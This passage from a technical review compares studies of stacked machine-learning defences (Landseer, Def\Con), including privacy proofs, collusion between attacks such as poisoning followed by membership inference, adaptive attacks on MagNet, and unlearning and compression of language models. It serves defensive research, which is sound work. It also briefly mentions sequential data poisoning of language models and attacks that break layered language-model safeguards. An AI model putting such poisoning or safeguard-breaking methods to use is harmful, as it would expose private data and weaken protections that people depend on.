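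This method, which Sharma and colleagues call root-cause analysis, identifies which defences conflict but does not explain why. It would have identified the watermark and private training as a conflicting pair without revealing the role of clipping.

### Conflicts the search can miss

The published procedure examines smaller stacks only if a larger one shows a change. Suppose B cancelled the loss between A and C2, so that A reduced accuracy by only one point in both of the largest stacks (with C1 and C2 in either order). The search would stop before examining A and C2 without B, and an owner who planned to use just those two defences would lose 10 points of accuracy without a warning. Landseer has already run the smaller stack, so the owner can avoid this by checking its result directly.

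A defence with a strong effect of its own can also hide a conflict. Say A is adversarial training and lowers accuracy from 90% to 83% by itself. C2 alone gives 88%, and the two together give 68%. Adding A costs 20 points in the pair, but it already costs seven without any other defence. The search traces the loss back to A alone and doesn't report the pair, although combining the two costs far more than their separate effects would suggest. A simple calculation separates the extra loss, where *s* is the accuracy of each stack and ∅ is the undefended model:

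$$s(A,C_2)-s(A)-s(C_2)+s(\varnothing)=68-83-88+90=-13$$

The pair is 13 points less accurate than it would be if the two defences' separate losses added up. In the earlier table, where A had no effect by itself, the same calculation gives −10, which matches the change the search found.

The published steps also don't make clear whether a smaller stack must show the same kind of change as the larger one. They check only whether it shows some interference, but the description of the example refers to "the same interference", which suggests a comparison score by score. If the program accepts any interference, it could trace a drop in accuracy in a large stack to a smaller one in which only the explanation score changed.

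### Size, direction and type of a change

Scores vary a little between runs, so Landseer ignores small differences. It reports no interference for changes below 2%, and classes those between 2% and 5% as moderate and those above 5% as severe. The 2% limit is stricter than the 3% deviation that Sharma and colleagues accept as normal variation when they reproduce a published result. Szyller and Asokan counted a loss of ordinary accuracy as a conflict only above 10 points, so a fall from 77% to 70% would be severe in Landseer but not a conflict by their standard.

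In Landseer's results, "interference" is broader than "conflict" because it includes improvements as well as losses. For example, a filter that removes bad data may make adversarial training more effective, and Landseer records this gain the same way as a loss, with the direction marked.

After finding a change, Landseer compares the affected stack with its neighbours and assigns a type:

- **Global interference** appears whenever a certain tool is in the stack. If pruning lowered the watermark's accuracy in every stack on the face classifier, this would be global.
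- **Ordering interference** appears only in a particular order, as when an outlier filter removes watermarked images that an earlier step has just added.
- **Pairwise interference** involves exactly two tools, whose scores differ when they work together from when they work separately.

Landseer detects ordering interference by linking stacks that contain the same tools in a different order. If a watermark fails only when the filter comes second, the owner can swap the two steps and keep both defences. Reordering does not resolve a global or pairwise conflict, so the owner would have to change the settings, replace a tool or accept the loss.

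### One recipe for each defence

Landseer runs each defence with one configuration. Sharma and colleagues also kept the training procedure from each original paper, including the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates) and the schedule for the size of those updates. This stays close to the published defences but makes some results harder to interpret. If two defences need different optimisers and the model gets worse, Landseer counts this as negative interference, even if the defences would work well together under a shared optimiser.

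A watermark might fail at one noise level in private training and survive at a lower one. With three settings per defence, a stack of four defences has 81 versions to test, and 700 such stacks have 56,700. Sharma and colleagues leave searching these settings to future work. For now, a conflict in Landseer's results applies only to the tested settings, and an owner who needs both defences would have to try other settings before ruling out the pair.

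## Fifteen pairs of defences where studies can be compared

Earlier studies had already evaluated some of the pairs that Landseer can run. Sharma and colleagues tested fifteen such pairs on CIFAR10 with a ResNet20 network and compared their conclusions with those of five earlier works. Two of these are the papers by Duddu and colleagues and by Szyller and Asokan. Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum studied fingerprints made from adversarial examples in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples* (2019). Hayes, Balle and Kumar combined adversarial and private training in *Learning to be adversarially robust and differentially private* (2022). The fifth is an article by Strobel and Shokri on data privacy and trustworthy machine learning.

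| Pair | Landseer's verdict | Earlier work that agrees | Earlier work that disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, pruning | conflict | Duddu and colleagues | |
| Adversarial training, fingerprint | conflict | Lukas and colleagues | Duddu and colleagues; Szyller and Asokan |
| Adversarial training, explanations | conflict | | Duddu and colleagues |
| Adversarial training, privacy method at deployment | conflict | Hayes and colleagues; Strobel and Shokri | |
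| Backdoor watermark, adversarial training | conflict | Duddu and colleagues; Szyller and Asokan | |
| Backdoor watermark, pruning | conflict | Duddu and colleagues | |
| Private training, fingerprint | conflict | | Duddu and colleagues; Szyller and Asokan |
| Private training, input cleaning | conflict | Hayes and colleagues | |
| Private training, explanations | none | Duddu and colleagues | |
| Private training, pruning | none | Strobel and Shokri | |
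| Outlier filter, private training | none | Strobel and Shokri | |
| Backdoor watermark, explanations | none | Duddu and colleagues | |
| Pruning, fingerprint | none | Duddu and colleagues | |
| Pruning, explanations | none | Duddu and colleagues | |
| Fingerprint, explanations | none | Duddu and colleagues | |

Landseer found conflicts in eight of the fifteen pairs and none in the other seven. Thirteen of these verdicts agree with at least one earlier work, and three contradict at least one. Adversarial training with a fingerprint counts in both groups because the earlier works disagree with each other. The preprint's text splits the thirteen agreements into eight conflicts and seven non-conflicts, which adds up to fifteen, but its table shows six and seven. Sharma and colleagues don't publish the scores behind the verdicts, so readers mostly can't tell which defence in a pair got worse,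 or by how much.

### What the agreements rest on

Six of the thirteen agreements match experiments that Duddu and colleagues ran on the same kind of pair. The most useful match is adversarial training followed by pruning. In their tests, accuracy on attacked images fell from 77% to 46% on FashionMNIST and from 37% to zero on faces. The face result looked doubtful because the combined model classified 80% of ordinary faces correctly, the same as the undefended model. Adversarial training alone lowers that figure to 73% and pruning alone to 65%, so the results would also fit a model that never had adversarial training. Landseer also found a conflict, using a different pruning method and dataset, which makes a real conflict more likely.

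The agreement on watermarks and pruning is weaker evidence. Both groups used a patch backdoor as the watermark and a pruning method designed to remove backdoors, so they were almost certain to get the same result.

In some of the other agreements, the studies reach the same verdict from different findings. For the backdoor watermark with adversarial training, Szyller and Asokan measured a loss of robustness, while Sharma and colleagues describe a suppressed watermark. Duddu and colleagues did not test private training with explanations, but relied on a result by Patel and colleagues, who designed a private algorithm specifically for producing explanations. Landseer instead applied a standard explanation method to a privately trained model.

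### Robust and private training in one model

Duddu and colleagues report that Hayes and colleagues trained models for robustness and privacy at once and found that the models did less well on new images. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to combining adversarial perturbations with gradient clipping. One plausible reason is that perturbed images have higher losses and larger gradients, so clipping removes more of each gradient while the noise stays the same size.

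Landseer can't repeat this experiment, because it allows only one training defence per model. Sharma and colleagues instead combined adversarial training with a privacy method at deployment, and private training with a network that cleans users' inputs. Both pairs conflicted, and they count both as confirming Hayes and colleagues' result. But if the defences act at the stages given, neither pair clips the gradient of a perturbed training image, so these conflicts probably have another cause. Strobel and Shokri, as Sharma and colleagues summarise them, argue instead that adversarial training shifts the decision boundary in a way that helps membership inference, which can happen without a second defence.

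The results of Hayes and colleagues also do not prove that the two goals are incompatible. Suppose a training program makes four altered versions of one photograph, clips each version's gradient to length *C* and adds the clipped gradients. That photograph can shift the total by up to 4*C*, but the noise is only large enough to hide a shift of *C*. Duddu and colleagues describe a method by Wu and colleagues that averages the gradients of all versions, then clips the average, so the photograph's influence stays within *C*. Another method, by Bu and colleagues, builds private training into the adversarial objective without breaking the privacy guarantee.

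### How the two kinds of fingerprint work

The two disputed fingerprint verdicts concern dataset inference, which uses the distance between a record and the model's decision boundary. Szyller and Asokan used a variant called Blind Walk, which moves an image step by step in a random direction until the model's answer changes, then measures the distance covered. Training images tend to lie further from the boundary than other images, and the owner trains a small classifier to tell the two groups apart by these distances. To check a suspect model, the owner repeats the walk on it with some of the training images, and a statistical test gives the p-value.

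Dataset inference therefore uses the private training data twice, once to build the fingerprint and again to check a suspect.

The fingerprints by Lukas and colleagues are adversarial examples chosen so that copies of the owner's model make the same mistake on them but independent models don't. The owner only has to send these images to a suspect model and compare the answers. Sending them can expose private data if the owner made them from training photographs, because each fingerprint is then a slightly altered private record.

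### Adversarial training with a fingerprint

Szyller and Asokan expected adversarial training to harm dataset inference, because it moves the decision boundary around every training record. But dataset inference still gave p-values at or below 10⁻³⁰ on all three datasets. Song and colleagues' membership inference results may explain why. Adversarial training made their models far more stable around training images than around new ones, and dataset inference relies on much the same difference.

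Sharma and colleagues found a conflict between adversarial training and dataset inference on the same dataset and architecture. Their adversarial training method was TRADES, which minimises

$$L(f(x),\,y)+\beta\max_{\delta\in S} D\big(f(x),\,f(x+\delta)\big)$$

The first term fits the correct label *y* on the plain image *x*. The second penalises the largest difference *D* that a permitted change δ can cause in the output of the model *f*. The weight β was 6. Szyller and Asokan used the method of Mądry and colleagues, which trains directly on the attacked image. The two methods can shape the boundary differently, and Sharma and colleagues suggest this may explain the opposite verdicts.

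They also object that Szyller and Asokan published the fingerprint's score but not the robustness score. Szyller and Asokan state that accuracy on attacked images stayed high, but they don't give the figure. The omission hardly matters for a fingerprint, because dataset inference only queries the finished model and so doesn't change how well it resists attacks. The objection would be serious for a watermark pair, because a watermark changes the model.

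The same reasoning helps interpret Landseer's verdict. A fingerprint can't lower the model's robustness or accuracy, so the verdict makes sense only if it is based on the fingerprint's own confidence score. A change in any other score would have to come from random variation or a fault in the pipeline.

The table lists Duddu and colleagues as a second work that disagrees with Landseer, but they did not run this pair. Def\Con predicted alignment, and Duddu and colleagues took Szyller and Asokan's result as the correct answer. The disagreement over dataset inference is therefore between two experiments, Landseer's and Szyller and Asokan's.

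Duddu and colleagues report that the fingerprints developed by Lukas and colleagues failed when either the owner's model or the copy had adversarial training. This is unsurprising, since adversarial training teaches a model to avoid the mistakes these fingerprints depend on. A thief could therefore weaken the fingerprint by training the copy adversarially. The result is weak evidence about dataset inference, which measures distances instead of looking for shared mistakes.

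The studies also use different standards for fingerprints. Szyller and Asokan count a p-value above 0.001 as a failure, while Duddu and colleagues allow up to 0.05. Landseer's fingerprint uses a significance level of 0.01, but its verdict depends on whether a confidence score fell by more than 2%. A fingerprint could lose that much and still be strong enough to prove ownership.

### Private training with a fingerprint

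Under private training with an epsilon of 3, Szyller and Asokan again measured p-values of at most 10⁻³⁰. This held even on CIFAR10, where the private model classified only 38% of ordinary images correctly. Private training limits how much the model reveals about whether any one record was in the training data, but dataset inference combines evidence from many records, so small differences can add up to a very low p-value.

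Another possible explanation is that the test responds to similar data as well as to the same data. Szyller and Asokan split the CIFAR10 training images at random into two halves and trained a model on each. The owner's model had a p-value of 10⁻²³. The other model, trained on none of the owner's images, had a p-value of 10⁻¹², so it would have been wrongly identified as stolen. A low p-value after private training therefore doesn't prove that traces of particular records survived. If the face company and a competitor bought different photographs from the same vendor, the company could falsely accuse the competitor of theft.

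Sharma and colleagues found a conflict for this pair too, at a target epsilon of 50. All else being equal, a lower epsilon needs more noise in private training, so if that noise damaged the fingerprint, the damage should be greater at the earlier study's epsilon of 3. But the conflict appeared at 50 and not at 3, so the difference in epsilon can't easily explain the disagreement. The clipping limits (2 in Landseer, 1 in the earlier study) and the scores also differed. Sharma and colleagues say it is unclear which network Szyller and Asokan used for which dataset, but the earlier paper lists ResNet20 for CIFAR10, the same combination as Landseer.

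### Other fingerprint combinations

Duddu and colleagues measured several more pairs that include dataset inference, and Landseer adds one with input cleaning.

| Combined with | Result |
|---|---|
| Backdoor removal by fine-tuning | p-value below 0.05 |
| Backdoor removal by pruning | p-value below 0.05; no conflict in Landseer |
| Data watermark | p-value below 0.05, and the watermark test succeeded every time |
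| Explanations | p-value below 0.05; no conflict in Landseer |
| Fairness penalty | p-value of 0.68, so the fingerprint failed |
| Input cleaning | neither score changed in Landseer |

Duddu and colleagues report only that a p-value is below 0.05, so the entry would look the same if pruning weakened the evidence by raising the p-value from 10⁻³⁰ to 0.04. The input-cleaning result is also expected, because that defence does not change the classifier. Sharma and colleagues suggest that input cleaning combines better with a fingerprint than adversarial training does, but an owner would still have to check that input cleaning gives enough robustness.

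### Why epsilon stays fixed while an attack score can move

Duddu and colleagues measure privacy with epsilon, while Landseer uses the area under the ROC curve of a membership inference attack. These two measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same pair of defences.

Epsilon can't get worse after private training unless a later step uses the private data again. Let *M* be the private training procedure and *g* any later processing of the model, such as pruning that uses no private images. For any set of outcomes *O*, let *T* be the set of models that *g* turns into an outcome in *O*. Then

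$$\Pr[g(M(D))\in O]=\Pr[M(D)\in T]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D')\in T]+\delta=e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[g(M(D'))\in O]+\delta$$

The inequality in the middle is the original guarantee, applied to *T*. The processed model therefore has the same ε and δ as the original, which is the post-processing property of differential privacy. If *g* is random, the argument holds for each random outcome and so for their average. The proof requires *g* to process a given model the same way whether the training set was *D* or *D′*. If *g* also reads the training set, *T* can differ between the two and the proof fails.

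A study that scores privacy by epsilon will therefore never find that such a step harmed privacy. When Duddu and colleagues added an API watermark to privately trained models, they reported epsilons of 1.36 on FashionMNIST and 2.89 on faces, the same as for private training alone. The theorem already guarantees these values, so they did not need a new measurement, and only the watermark's score could have revealed a conflict.

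An attack score can change even when epsilon does not. Suppose the area under the attack's curve is 0.52 on a private model, barely better than guessing, and 0.58 after pruning. Landseer would call this a severe conflict, while a study using epsilon would report no change. Both would be right, because epsilon limits how well any attack can do, while the area measures how well one attack did.

The guarantee does set a ceiling for the area. Consider an attacker who guesses whether one particular record was in the training data. If δ is ignored, the rate of correct accusations can be at most e^ε times the rate of false ones, and the same limit applies to the attacker's "not in the data" answers. The best curve that satisfies both limits has the area

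$$\text{AUC}_{\max}=\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}$$

At an epsilon of 1.36, the ceiling is 0.80, so the rise from 0.52 to 0.58 is compatible with the guarantee.

Such a rise means different things for different attackers. Someone who has the private model's weights could prune the model in the same way and run the same attack, so the higher score reflects an existing leak that the first attack missed. Someone who can only send queries may gain from the pruning, because the model's answers can then reveal information that was previously hidden in the weights. The epsilon guarantee applies to both attackers, because it limits what the weights themselves reveal.

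Fingerprints don't change the model, so an attack on the model's answers should succeed equally often with and without one. The choice of privacy score therefore can't by itself explain Landseer's conflict between private training and dataset inference. But Sharma and colleagues name this choice as an obstacle to comparing the studies, because they say Szyller and Asokan judged private training by classification accuracy, while Landseer uses membership inference.

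### Later steps that use the private data again

Duddu and colleagues' rule that defences applied after private training add no privacy loss is too broad. Dataset inference measures the private records again, so the privacy guarantee doesn't cover the classifier the owner trains on those measurements, or a published test result. The original model's epsilon stays the same because its weights don't change. But when the owner checks a suspect model online, the owner sends the training photographs to whoever runs that model's service.

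Explanations can raise the same problem. Duddu and colleagues used DeepLift to compare each image with a blank one, which contains no private data. Landseer uses DeepSHAP, which compares an image with a set of background images. If those come from the private training set, the explanations depend on private records in a way the original epsilon doesn't cover. Pruning can raise the problem too, because Landseer's after-training defences take a dataset as well as a model. Using public images would keep the guarantee intact.

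### Comparing an epsilon of 50 with an epsilon of 3

| Experiment | Epsilon | Factor e^ε | Highest possible attack area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duddu and colleagues, FashionMNIST | 1.36 | 3.9 | 0.80 |
| Duddu and colleagues, faces | 2.89 | 18 | 0.95 |
| Szyller and Asokan, all datasets | 3 | 20 | 0.95 |
| Sharma and colleagues, CIFAR10 | 50 | 5 × 10²¹ | 1.00 |

At Landseer's setting, the measured attack score is the only evidence of privacy, and a change in that score is weak evidence about a model trained at an epsilon of 3.

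Conflicts in which private training harms another defence may carry over better, but mainly from weaker privacy to stronger. If a little noise ruins a watermark, more noise probably will too, so a conflict at an epsilon of 50 is a warning for an owner who plans to use 3. Finding no conflict at 50 is much less reassuring. Landseer found none between private training and an outlier filter, pruning or explanations, but an owner who needs strong privacy would have to test these three pairs again. A defence that survives at 3 should usually survive at 50, and one that fails at 3 may still work at 50.

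Epsilon is only a rough guide to the strength of the noise. Duddu and colleagues used the same relative noise and the same clipping limit on both datasets, yet epsilon was twice as high for the faces. This is probably because there were only 11,852 face images, against 60,000 clothing images, so each face was used in a larger share of the training steps. Clipping also acts at any epsilon, so if clipping alone stops a model from learning a watermark, raising epsilon by reducing the noise will not restore it.

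### Adversarial training with explanations

Both groups ran experiments on this pair. Duddu and colleagues applied DeepLift to a small two-layer network on FashionMNIST and a larger network on faces, and judged the pair to be aligned. Sharma and colleagues applied DeepSHAP to ResNet20 on CIFAR10 and found a conflict, mainly in the explanation score.

DeepLift gives each pixel a contribution to the model's output. The contributions should add up to the difference between the output for the image and the output for a blank image. Duddu and colleagues use the gap between the two as the explanation error:

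$$\text{error}=\left|\sum_i c_i-\big(f(x)-f(0)\big)\right|$$

Here *cᵢ* is the contribution of pixel *i*, *f*(*x*) is the output for the image and *f*(0) is the output for the blank image. If *f*(*x*) is 3.0, *f*(0) is 1.0 and the contributions add up to 1.9, the error is 0.1.

With adversarial training, this error fell from 0.59 to 0.15 on faces but rose from 0.12 to 0.22 on FashionMNIST. Robustness was slightly better on both datasets than with adversarial training alone. The rise on FashionMNIST makes the pair a conflict by Duddu and colleagues' own standard, which would agree with Landseer.

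Neither verdict is much evidence of whether the explanations became more useful. Multiplying all of a model's output scores by ten would also multiply the error by ten, although every prediction and the relative importance of every pixel would stay the same. Adversarial training can change the size of the outputs, which may explain part of the rise on clothing and the fall on faces. Sharma and colleagues give no formula for their explanation score, so it may not measure the same property. Tsipras and colleagues, cited by Duddu and colleagues, found that adversarial training makes a model's gradients easier to interpret. An explanation could therefore become clearer to a person while its contributions add up less exactly.

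## Attackers who target the whole stack

Landseer tests each defence in a stack against the kind of attack it was built to stop. An attacker may use one attack to prepare for another, or design a single attack around all the defences at once. Sharma and colleagues set part of this problem aside by taking each attacker's goals and abilities from the defences they include, and by assuming that combining threats creates no new class of attack that the combined defences would fail to address.

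### Why a testbed needs this assumption

Under this assumption, the number of attacks to run grows only as fast as the number of risks, so eight attacks produce eight scores for each stack. Without it, a tester would also have to try the attacks in combination, and eight attacks form 56 ordered pairs, plus longer sequences.

If the assumption is false, the scores remain correct for the attacks that Landseer ran, but they overstate the protection. Suppose the face company runs a membership inference attack and measures an area under the curve of 0.55, which is close to guessing. An attacker who had also planted records in the training data might reach 0.75 on the same stack. The company wouldn't discover this by testing for planted triggers and membership inference separately.

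Sharma and colleagues also leave attacks through the research code to ordinary risk assessment. This risk grows with every added defence, because each is another program with access to the photographs or the model. A tampered outlier filter, for example, could plant a backdoor instead of removing one.

### How one attack helps another

At USENIX Security 2026, Duddu and colleagues presented a framework for what they call collusion, in which attackers coordinate so that one attack improves another. One person running both attacks would gain the same advantage. Aalto SSG acknowledges that its earlier work on defences assumed independent attackers.

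Attackers with different goals have a reason to cooperate. Someone looking for an adversarial example may send a model thousands of queries and discard the answers once one image fools the model. An attacker who wants to train a copy of the model needs those queries and answers, so the two could share the cost of the queries or trade the data.

In one kind of collusion, an attacker poisons the training data to make a later attack easier. For example, a supplier could give the face company mislabelled photographs that resemble one person's. The model can then fit that person's real photograph only by memorising it, which makes it easier to tell that the photograph was in the training set. These mislabelled records contain no trigger, so the backdoor success rate could be low even when they are present. The framework tracks three things that poisoning can increase: the number of unusual records,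 how differently a model treats different datasets (such as training and new records), and how differently it treats groups of people.

The other kind takes place after training, when the attacker uses what they learn from one attack to carry out another. Many privacy attacks rely on shadow models, which the attacker trains to imitate the target and then practises on. Shadow models work better if the attacker has already reconstructed some of the target's training records or stolen a copy of the target.

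The framework predicts collusion when the first attack increases something that makes the second more effective. It covers 37 ordered pairs of attacks and predicts that the first will help the second in all but one, poisoning followed by model theft. Always predicting collusion would therefore give the same answer for 36 of the 37 pairs.

### Five new combinations of attacks

Duddu and colleagues tested five pairs they had not found in the literature. The table's last column covers all the poisoning rates, shadow model architectures or amounts of reconstructed data they tried. For model theft, it gives the results with the largest number of queries.

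| First attack | Second attack and score | Dataset | Second attack alone | After the first attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Model theft: accuracy of the copy | CIFAR10 | 85.9% | 75.7%–78.9% |
| | | CIFAR-100 | 56.1% | 31.7%–35.0% |
| Model theft | Telling whether a group makes up 45% or 55% of the training data | CelebA | 70.0% | 98.0%–99.0% |
| | | UTKFace | 55.0% | 91.5%–93.0% |
| Reconstruction | Membership inference: training images found | CIFAR10 | 1.5% | 2.1%–3.5% |
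| | | CIFAR-100 | 2.5% | 2.6%–2.8% |
| Reconstruction | Inferring a hidden attribute: area under the curve | CelebA | 0.69 | 0.71–0.74 |
| | | UTKFace | 0.63 | 0.65–0.67 |
| Reconstruction | Telling whether a group makes up 50% or 90% of the training data | CelebA | 63.4% | 80.8%–87.7% |
| | | UTKFace | 60.3% | 72.5%–75.3% |

The largest gains were in attacks that infer the make-up of the training data. On UTKFace, attacks using shadow models trained without querying the target did little better than guessing, while attacks using shadow models stolen from the target were right more than 90% of the time. Results were similar on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. But the attacker has to learn to distinguish models whose training data had proportions of 45% and 55%, and a single target has only one of these proportions. It is unclear from the description of the experiment how stolen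 models could represent both, so the size of the gain needs independent confirmation.

In the three pairs that start with reconstruction, the first attacker could see the model's gradients, as a participant can when several parties train a model together. Duddu and colleagues replaced 25%, 50% or 75% of the second attacker's data with images reconstructed from those gradients. Someone who can only send photographs to an age check would not have this access.

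The gain for membership inference was small. The test used 1,000 training images and 1,000 others, with the threshold set to flag about 1% of the others by mistake. On CIFAR-100, the attack found at best 28 training images instead of 25, which could be chance. On CIFAR-10, the number rose from 15 to 35 with half the data replaced, then fell to 21 with three quarters replaced. Duddu and colleagues suggest that inexact reconstructions act like mislabelled records, and that their errors add up.

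As predicted, poisoning did not help model theft, but the experiment gives little evidence about why. The stolen copies became less accurate mainly because the target model did. Its accuracy fell from 87% to between 75% and 78% on CIFAR-10, and from 62% to between 30% and 34% on CIFAR-100. A similar patch on 10% of the training images lowered the face classifier's accuracy by only half a percentage point, so something else may have gone wrong in these runs. The paper's text also gives poisoning rates of 0.05% to 0.2%, chosen to avoid such damage, whereas its results list 5% to 20%.

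### What collusion changes for a stack

All five experiments attacked undefended models, so they don't show how much collusion weakens a stack. Every attack they used was already known, so they also don't refute Landseer's assumption if "class of attack" is defined narrowly. But the assumption is useful only if the defences hold up against the strengthened version of each attack, and the defences' scores come from tests against the ordinary version.

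Some stacks also have no defence to strengthen against a particular attack. Landseer, for example, includes none against inference about the training data as a whole, which was the attack that gained most. Private training doesn't prevent this inference, because it hides the influence of a single record, and a property such as the share of women in a dataset depends on thousands of records.

A proved epsilon holds up well against collusion aimed at one person's record, because it already covers an attacker who controls all the other records. At an epsilon of 1, no membership inference attack can have an area under the ROC curve above 0.73 (ignoring δ), with or without planted data. This limit assumes that the attacker sees only what the private procedure releases, not the raw gradients. Landseer's epsilon of 50 gives no such protection.

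Duddu and colleagues also point out that an attacker who already has the model's weights doesn't need a stolen copy, and one who has the training data doesn't need reconstructions. A tester can therefore cover many combinations at once by giving a single attacker the weights and part of the training data from the start. This shortcut doesn't cover poisoning, which requires training the model again.

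Two other attacks remain largely untested. In one, the first attacker could watch how well the second does and adjust over several rounds, which Duddu and colleagues expect to increase the damage. In the other, several attackers could poison different stages of training. Duddu and colleagues' framework does not cover this case, but *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a threat model of this kind for language models.

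### When a protective step leaks data

A defence can also create a new leak. Suppose the face company removes near-duplicate photographs and then trains privately. An attacker has supplied 20 photographs, each very similar to a particular person's photograph but not to one another. If that person's photograph is in the dataset, the filter finds 20 matches for it and deletes the whole group; otherwise, it keeps all 20 of the attacker's photographs.

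One person's photograph can therefore change the filtered dataset by 20 records. Differential privacy gives a weaker guarantee for groups of records, so at an epsilon of 1 the factor in the guarantee rises from 2.7 for one record to about 5 × 10⁸ for 20 (again ignoring δ). The company's software would still report an epsilon of 1, because it calculates epsilon only for the training step.

In *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) showed that components around a model, such as filters on its training data or outputs, can reveal more private information than the model does alone. One of their examples was removing duplicates before private training.

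This affects how to read Landseer's finding that an outlier filter and private training don't conflict. Its filter assumes that 10% of the images are outliers, so adding one image may change its decision about others. A membership inference attack on the trained model could miss the resulting leak unless the attacker had planted images to exploit it. The company could avoid the problem with a filter that judges each photograph separately by a fixed rule learned from public data. Adding one photograph would then change the filtered dataset by at most one record, and the original epsilon would hold.

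### Adversarial training with MagNet

Owners sometimes combine two defences against the same risk, hoping that one will catch what the other misses. In Landseer's tests, adversarial training with an input cleaner gave a robustness score more than 5% better than either defence alone. Sharma and colleagues suggest that such pairs could serve as a layered defence.

The cleaner was MagNet, which Meng and Chen introduced in 2017. It uses autoencoders, networks trained to reproduce ordinary images. If an autoencoder reproduces an input poorly, MagNet can reject the input as suspicious. Otherwise it passes the reproduced image to the classifier, because reproducing an image should remove much of a small perturbation.

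The value of the reported gain depends on whether the attack took MagNet into account. Let *g* be the cleaner, *f* the classifier and δ̂ a perturbation that the attacker found by attacking *f* alone. Then

$$L\big(f(g(x+\hat{\delta})),\,y\big)\ \le\ \max_{\delta\in S}\,L\big(f(g(x+\delta)),\,y\big)$$

The left side is the loss when the attacker ignores the cleaner, and the right side is the highest loss an attacker can cause by planning for it. Because δ̂ is one of the permitted perturbations, the left side can never exceed the right. Sharma and colleagues don't name the attack they used to compute their robustness score or describe adapting it to MagNet.

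The omission matters because Carlini and Wagner reported in 2017 that attacks designed for MagNet defeated it with only slightly larger changes to the images. Adversarial training might still protect the combined model, but MagNet's contribution could disappear. Some of the measured gain may also be noise. In one of Landseer's larger stacks, adding a fingerprint improved the same score by more than 5%, even though the fingerprint doesn't change the model.

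The combination could be weaker than adversarial training alone, because MagNet alters the images it accepts. If an attacker finds an image that MagNet pushes outside the range covered by adversarial training, the classifier may get it wrong when it would otherwise have classified it correctly. A component that only rejects inputs can't make the classifier easier to fool, because the attacker still has to fool the classifier and must also avoid rejection.

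Several of Landseer's other favourable pairs include MagNet or the outlier filter. MagNet caused no loss when paired with a fingerprint, and the filter caused none when paired with a watermark. The filter also appeared to improve adversarial training, and its own score rose when that training followed it, although the filter had finished running before the training began. Duddu and colleagues' tests of Def\Con can't confirm these results, because the 11 defences tested include neither an input cleaner like MagNet nor an outlier filter. An attacker who knows the filter could run candidate records through a copy of it and plant only those that pass.

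### Why layers protect less than expected

If two defences fail independently and each stops 99% of randomly chosen attacks, together they stop 99.99%, or all but one in 10,000. But an attacker who can make 10,000 random attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once, and with 30,000 attempts the chance is 95%. An attacker who follows gradients usually needs far fewer attempts than one who guesses.

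The attacker may also be able to work on one layer at a time. If the attacker can tell which defence rejected an input, defeat each defence separately and combine the results, the expected number of attempts falls from 10,000 to about 200. Layers can still make attacks slower and easier to notice, but the percentages for the individual defences don't predict by how much.

He, Wei and colleagues attacked three combinations of defences in *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017). Two had parts designed to work together, and the third was made from three independent detectors. Attacks designed for each combination succeeded with small changes to the images. The defences were early ones, so the result doesn't prove that every combination fails.

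Later work showed that even recent defences are hard to test properly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got past 13 published defences whose inventors had already tried to test them with adaptive attacks. Researchers have also broken layered safeguards on language models with attacks designed for the whole system.

### What an adequate test would take

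To measure robustness, the tester has to attack the cleaner and the classifier as one system. This is awkward in Landseer because its defences run in separate containers and exchange files, so gradients can't pass directly between them. The tester could load both networks into a single program, or use an attack that needs only the system's final outputs.

The single-defence baselines need equally strong attacks. Suppose a standard attack leaves 50% accuracy with adversarial training alone and 58% with MagNet added, while attacks adapted to each model leave 49% and 47%. With the standard attack, MagNet would appear to add eight points of accuracy when it actually removes two.

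Testing poisoning takes a lot of computation because the tester must retrain the models for every new set of planted records. For a stack of four defences, the tester would compare six models: the undefended one, four with a single defence each and one with the full stack. Training each model five times takes 30 runs for one poisoning strategy. Testing a separate strategy designed to help each of the seven later attacks in the collusion framework would take 210 runs, or 420 hours at two hours each.

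Privacy attacks require additional training. Duddu and colleagues used 64 shadow models for membership inference. An attacker who knows the stack would train each one with the same defences, which takes 128 hours at two hours per model. Repeating this for 700 stacks would take about ten years on one machine, although stacks that differ only at deployment could share shadow models. Someone also has to design the adaptive attacks, and an attack that defeats one cleaner or filter may need substantial changes for the next.

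The face company could reduce the work by using standard attacks to eliminate weak stacks and saving adaptive attacks for the few that remain. If a standard attack fools a stack on 80% of images, the company can reject that stack without designing a stronger attack. A stack that scores well against standard attacks still needs to be tested against adaptive ones.

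## Combined interventions on language models

The studies of watermarks, Def\Con and Landseer used image classifiers small enough to train hundreds of times. A language model with billions of parameters costs too much to retrain for every combination of defences, so developers change the finished model in steps. They might correct outdated facts, remove hazardous knowledge and then compress the model to run on cheaper hardware. Each step can weaken the effect of the previous one.

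Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, tested 417 combinations, mostly on Llama-3 8B. They call each step in a combination an intervention, and used ten methods of three kinds.

| Intervention | Purpose | Methods | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge editing | Change the model's answers to particular questions | fine-tuning, LoRA, MEMIT | Edit success: how closely the new answers match the intended ones |
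| Unlearning | Remove knowledge without retraining from scratch | gradient ascent, gradient difference, RMU | Accuracy on WMDP, 3,260 questions about hazardous biology and hacking; lower is better |
| Compression | Reduce memory and computing costs | Wanda and SparseGPT (pruning), GPTQ and AWQ (quantisation) | Accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test |

MEMIT calculates a change to a few layers that hold the fact being edited. LoRA trains small matrices and adds them to the existing weights. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by raising the loss on the unwanted text. Gradient difference does the same but also trains on unrelated text to preserve other abilities. RMU disturbs the model's internal signals when the input concerns the unwanted topic. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits.

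Only unlearning is a defence in the sense used for classifiers. Compression matters because developers apply it to almost every language model they deploy, including models with defences.

### Two measures of composition

Kolbeinsson and colleagues apply each pair in both orders. Let $s_{AB}$ be a score between 0 and 1 when A comes first, and $s_{BA}$ the same score when B comes first. For a single choice of settings, the measures are

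$$\text{order-free error}=1-\max(s_{AB},s_{BA}),\qquad \text{order sensitivity}=|s_{AB}-s_{BA}|$$

The first formula in the paper contains "min", but the paper's description and results use the better order. For a range of settings, such as several compression levels, the measures become areas above or between two curves.

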